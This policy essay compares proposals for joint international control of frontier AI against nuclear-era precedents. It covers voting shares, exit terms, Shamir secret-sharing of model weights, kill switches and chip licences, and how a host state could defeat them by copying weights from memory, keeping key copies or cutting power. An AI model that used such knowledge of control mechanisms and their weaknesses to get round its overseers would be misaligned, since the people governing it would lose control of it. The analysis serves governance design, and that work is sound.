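Britain and the United States tried a form of joint control during the Second World War. Britain had led the early research on an atomic bomb, but by the start of 1943 the Americans were ahead and were telling their ally much less. *List of papers*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that Winston Churchill wrote to Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins that February to remind him about reciprocity and ask for cooperation to resume.

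Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement in Quebec in August. Under its terms, as reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, the two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to a third country unless both consented. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange results freely, but sharing information about the large production plants required special arrangements approved by a joint committee. British scientists therefore helped to design the bomb at Los Alamos but learned little about how the Americans made plutonium.

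On paper, Britain had a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, and in July 1945 it formally consented to an attack on Japan. But the United States held all the bombs and the plants that made them, so the veto depended on the Americans keeping their promise.

The promise did not last. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both decided to end it. When Roosevelt died the following April, American officials had no authenticated copy of this agreement, and the secretary of war had to ask Britain for a photocopy, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. In August 1946 Congress banned sharing most atomic information with other countries. The law's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, had not known about the Quebec Agreement. Britain gave up its veto in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952.

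Roosevelt and Churchill kept their agreement so secret that American legislators broke it without realising. A council that wants joint control of an AI system would need both the host state's legislature and the developer to know what the government has promised.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by a group of American officials and advisers in March 1946, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. No country would be allowed to do such work on its own, so the discovery of a national plant would be a warning whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a country that seized the ones on its soil would not gain an overwhelming lead.

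The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspections would not be enough to control atomic energy. One reason, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, was that inspectors would not know enough to recognise new threats. The staff of the report's proposed international authority would learn to recognise them by doing the research themselves. AI inspectors who have never trained a frontier model face a similar difficulty.

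President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first. *you need to know about the baruch plan* sums up the Soviet complaint as having to accept intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" of American disarmament. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

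The American monopoly on knowledge explains part of this failure. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and factories early, while the United States would have released what it knew in stages and kept its bombs until the end. If the plan had broken down halfway, the Americans would have known where Soviet industry was and would still have had the only working weapons. The size of the American stockpile was also secret, so Soviet leaders could not have been sure that the United States had given up every bomb.

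However, the United States lacked knowledge too. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. If American leaders had known how short their monopoly would be, they might have offered better terms in 1946.

Sharing American atomic secrets would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had already given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stalin knew a great deal about how to build a bomb and still wanted his own. The two governments also disagreed about whether a veto could block punishment for violations, and neither trusted the other to finish carrying out the plan once it had begun.

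### Four proposals for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. The paper proposes that one secure facility, in a neutral country such as Singapore, be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on the computing used to train a model. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the consortium should isolate its network and require security clearances for its staff.

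Another proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes a US-led body modelled on Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The body would hire one or more companies to build AGI, while its members stopped training frontier models elsewhere. Forethought presents this as work in progress and is unsure whether such a project is desirable.

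In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop countries from building superintelligence, rather than have them build it together. Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and give a council of the United States and China joint oversight of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would rule out training a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times the permitted computing.

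Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar limit and asks how it should end.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | US-China draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states | Nine founders, including the US; others can buy shares | Open to all states, but only the US and China start on the council | NATO members and China |
| Voting rule | None given | The US has 52% of votes; major decisions need two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Council members must agree, and each can veto the technical staff | Members must agree on when to relax the limit |
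| Who sees what | Vetted researchers, each in a separate compartment | No rule on sharing test results | The US and China see everything; others may get summaries | Not specified |
| Who holds the weights | The consortium | The project, with the founders sharing the key | Developers, but technical staff can demand copies from monitored runs | Developers |
| Exit | None given | No terms for leaving; members renegotiate within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | 12 months' notice, and the leaver gives up its large chip clusters | 4 months' notice; a five-year term that members can extend by two |

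Under the Intelsat proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to make every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would require two thirds of the vote and the support of six of the nine founders. Whether the United States could reach two thirds alone depends on how the project counts votes. Companies may buy up to 23% of the shares, but without voting rights. If they bought the full 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. Only the founder requirement would then restrain it, and the draft treaty at the end of the note omits that requirement.

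Intelsat had a simpler way to restrain its largest member, the United States. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, Europe could only delay such a decision. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. They also had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data, a right that the proposal for AGI does not include.

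### Leaving an agreement

A member that can leave at any time may use the agreement to learn from the others and then overtake them. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to join or may cheat. Finke derives his notice period for leaving from a case in which an outsider suddenly obtains enough chips to compete. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member bound by a four-month notice period could respond before the outsider overtook it. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about three quarters required longer notice.

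Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This would protect the other members if the state complied. But a state that leaves because it wants to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its chips first, and the draft's main remedy is that other members may then use force. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

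Finke also considers how the agreement could end if it succeeds. None of the earlier treaties he examined set specific conditions for ending this way. He suggests that a new organisation should spend the five years working out what would make further development safe, after which the members would have to accept its conditions. This means nobody has to guess the conditions now, but developers could prepare to rush ahead if they expected the talks to fail.

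### Keys that several members hold

Intelsat for AGI would encrypt the model's weights so that no founder could decrypt them alone. One way to do this is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step. It gives the first member the line's height after one step, which is 10, the second member the height after two steps, 13, and the third member the height after three, 16. Any two members can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One member has only a single point, and a line through that point could start at any height. (Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, so one point reveals nothing about the key.) To require six of nine members, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

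If unlocking the model takes six of the founders' nine pieces, any four founders can keep it locked by refusing, and the project can lose three pieces without losing the model. If a founder leaves, the others can make that founder's piece useless by creating new pieces that don't work with the old ones and destroying their own old pieces.

The method protects weights in storage, but the host can get around it when somebody creates the key or uses the model. If the host's computer creates the key, the host could keep a copy. The chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so once six founders unlock it, the host might copy the weights from memory. Secure enclaves could make this harder, though nobody has yet shown that they work against a government that owns the building. The host could also train a new model on the same chips, using what its engineers learned from the old one,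 or cut the power and deny the system to everyone else.

Kill switches are meant to deal with a host that seizes the data centre. Forethought would put half the computing in the United States and give the leaders of all the founding countries access to the switches. A switch that waits for a signal from abroad is weak, because the host can cut the cable. Chips that stop unless several countries keep renewing their licence would be a stronger option, which Scher and colleagues mention but do not require in their draft. With a weekly licence, a host that seized the chips could still use them for up to a week, or longer if its engineers defeated the lock. A daily licence would shorten this, but a broken connection could then shut down a hospital's system overnight. Neither kind of switch can recall weights that the host has already copied.

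Shared keys have worked for weapons. Between 1959 and 1963, the American Thor missiles in England needed a British officer's key to launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. Both officers were at the site and could see what was happening, whereas a founder in Wellington with one ninth of a key might know only what the host tells it.

### A discovery on a Friday night

Suppose scientists in the host state discover late on a Friday night that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations. What happens next depends on who else is in the building and what they are allowed to do.

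In MAGIC, the scientists work for the consortium, so its managers could know within minutes and stop the work. Scientists in other compartments might hear nothing, and all of the scientists face prison if they disclose secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to vet research carefully before sharing it even with researchers from member countries, and they set no deadline for telling governments. The council could therefore go all weekend without knowing, and the consortium's managers would be the informed member. Governments with citizens on the team involved might hear first, through a private phone call. If the managers wanted to continue, the members would have no voting rule for overruling them.

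Under Intelsat for AGI, the contractor's scientists would be the first to learn of a danger, probably followed by the US government. The other founders have access to kill switches, but the draft doesn't require anyone to tell them that they might need to use one. The list of major decisions doesn't include whether to continue training, so the United States could decide that alone. The other founders would have to hear something before a vote on releasing the model, but that vote might be months away.

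The US-China draft does better if the model comes from a monitored training run. Inspectors from both countries must approve such a run on site, and the technical staff can monitor it and order a pause. They must pass everything they learn to both governments unfiltered. China could know about an American discovery by Saturday morning if the monitoring picks it up or the scientists report it. Britain or Brazil would learn of it only if the council or the head of the technical staff chose to tell them. The head can also tighten the computing limits for 30 days without waiting for the council.

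If the scientists find the ability in an older model, the draft does much less, because Scher and colleagues chose to control training and not everyday use. Suppose China hears a rumour and raises a formal concern at noon on Saturday. The United States must acknowledge it by midnight on Sunday and explain by noon on Thursday. If the explanation is unconvincing, China can ask for an inspection, with access within 24 hours of approval. But both council members must approve it, so the United States could refuse an inspection of its own laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this procedure is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote.

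The lack of inspection matters even more because the draft lets a member act alone on "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence. In an emergency, the member acting alone may use sabotage or military strikes without first trying other measures. A government that cannot inspect a laboratory might then attack it because of a rumour.

Finke's agreement has no rule for what happens that Friday, since it limits only training. A host that decided the discovery changed everything could give notice to leave, and the other members might first learn of the discovery from that notice. Many treaties require a departing member to state the extraordinary events behind its decision, which would give the others at least some information.

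Under a separate proposal from Forethought, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries once AI crosses an agreed threshold. The pause would give everyone time to act, but somebody would first have to announce that a model had crossed the threshold.

A simple solution would be to keep one duty officer from each of three members on site, with the right to see every test, call their government at once, and pause the system for three days. Suppose each officer has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. If any one of them can order a pause, they stop 99% of real dangers but also pause for 27% of harmless findings. If two must agree, they stop 90% of real dangers and pause for only 3% of harmless findings. Since a three-day pause causes little disruption, letting one officer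 order it is probably better for rare, serious findings, and requiring two is probably better for routine ones.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Whoever controlled the only superintelligent system might never have to give up that control, and the project's founders could become the world's rulers. One of Forethought's readers calls the plan a permanent dictatorship by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The fear is reasonable, although those five countries could not make a major decision alone, because that would take six founders.

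Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in a private company in control. Forethought expects members of a coalition to demand checks because each fears the others. Forethought's argument is stronger when members can stop one another than when one member has 52% of the votes and half of the chips. The US-China draft avoids building the dangerous system, but it still gives two governments a great deal of power over everyone else's chips and researchers.

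Joint projects may also decide slowly. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of its plan, because delay could let a competitor catch up or lead to mistakes in controlling the AI. Intelsat is a mildly encouraging precedent because it covered the whole world within five years of its founding, although satellites did not change from week to week as an AI system might. A joint project would need to let a few people stop work quickly, while keeping the slow procedures for restarting it.

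Each new member adds another way for secrets to leak. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrets can still be kept, pointing out that about 130,000 people worked on the American bomb without revealing its nature to the public. Stalin nevertheless learned of it through spies. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, came through the British team, which seems to support the worry about adding members. But the American physicist Theodore Hall also passed secrets from Los Alamos, and leaving Britain out would not have stopped him. Giving members test results but not the model's weights would limit the damage from a leak, since stolen results are much less useful to a thief than a stolen model.

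Smaller states have good reason to object to most of these designs. Under the US-China draft, they must accept inspections and limits on their chips, yet the council can amend the treaty without their consent. Forethought reserves 10% of shares in its project for countries that follow the rules, and admits that the project's founders represent only a small part of humanity. Hausenloy and colleagues promise every member an equal chance to benefit from the consortium's discoveries, but do not expect every member to see the research. A small state could gain more from a rotating seat among the duty officers than from a share of the profits, which would not help it judge whether the system is safe.

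The leader may not want to join. Forethought argues that partners can offer money, talent and secure supplies of chips, and can threaten to withhold what the leader needs. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. A leader sometimes shares without much pressure, as the United States did with Intelsat. It could have built the satellite network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed foreign countries to accept ground stations.

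AI gives the leader less reason to share than satellites did, because companies can sell access to a model almost anywhere without building a ground station. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A government that expects to keep that lead has much to lose from joint control, but it might prefer an agreement now if it expects to fall behind. The United States faced the same choice over nuclear weapons in 1946 and overestimated how long its lead would last.

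### Where four governments stand

In autumn 2026, no leading government was publicly offering to share control of its companies' models. The United States opposes any global regulatory body. Its dialogue and incident channel with China leave each country in sole control of its own systems, though they resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest before their proposed treaty, such as secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

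China is friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. But its support may not extend to oversight inside its laboratories. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. All the designs with shared oversight would need some such access.

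Britain told the Security Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, but it has been reluctant to regulate them. Wilkinson and colleagues say the British government promised AI rules and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Britain would be a founder of Intelsat for AGI and could contribute through its AI Security Institute. It would start without a seat on the US-China council.

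France wants an international framework. China signed the joint declaration at France's AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. France would have reason to dislike both designs that name their leading members. It is not among the nine founders in Forethought's design, though it could buy in later, and it would need an invitation to join the US-China council.

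### Whether only a crisis will open the way

Wilkinson and colleagues think better summits will not overcome these differences. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and smaller powers fear losing access to the technology. They think rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore, for example after an AI failure freezes financial markets. They point out that governments agreed on nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl and created the Financial Stability Board after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

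They don't want a crisis, which they warn can produce bad rules as easily as good ones. Governments should therefore draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, give their AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies and build the tools to shut a model down.

History gives stronger support to the advice to prepare than to the claim that a crisis is necessary. The United States founded Intelsat to win a contest for prestige, with no disaster to prompt it. A crisis is also not enough. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* concludes that a spectacular technology and a sense of crisis can make radical proposals acceptable. Hiroshima made international control of atomic energy an acceptable proposal, but the Baruch Plan still failed.

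The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, four months after the paper, was a small test of the argument. Governments and companies responded over the autumn with an incident channel, a voluntary accord and outside evaluators at OpenAI, but none of these measures gave another country any control over a model. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly answer that the attack did too little damage to change any government's interests. But that makes their claim hard to disprove, since anyone can call a crisis too small if no agreement follows it.

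In a larger crisis, too, the host state would start with most of the evidence. If governments had already stationed duty officers at the laboratory, several of them would know what had happened before negotiations began. Without those officers, the other governments would be bargaining over control of the system while relying on its owner to explain what had gone wrong.
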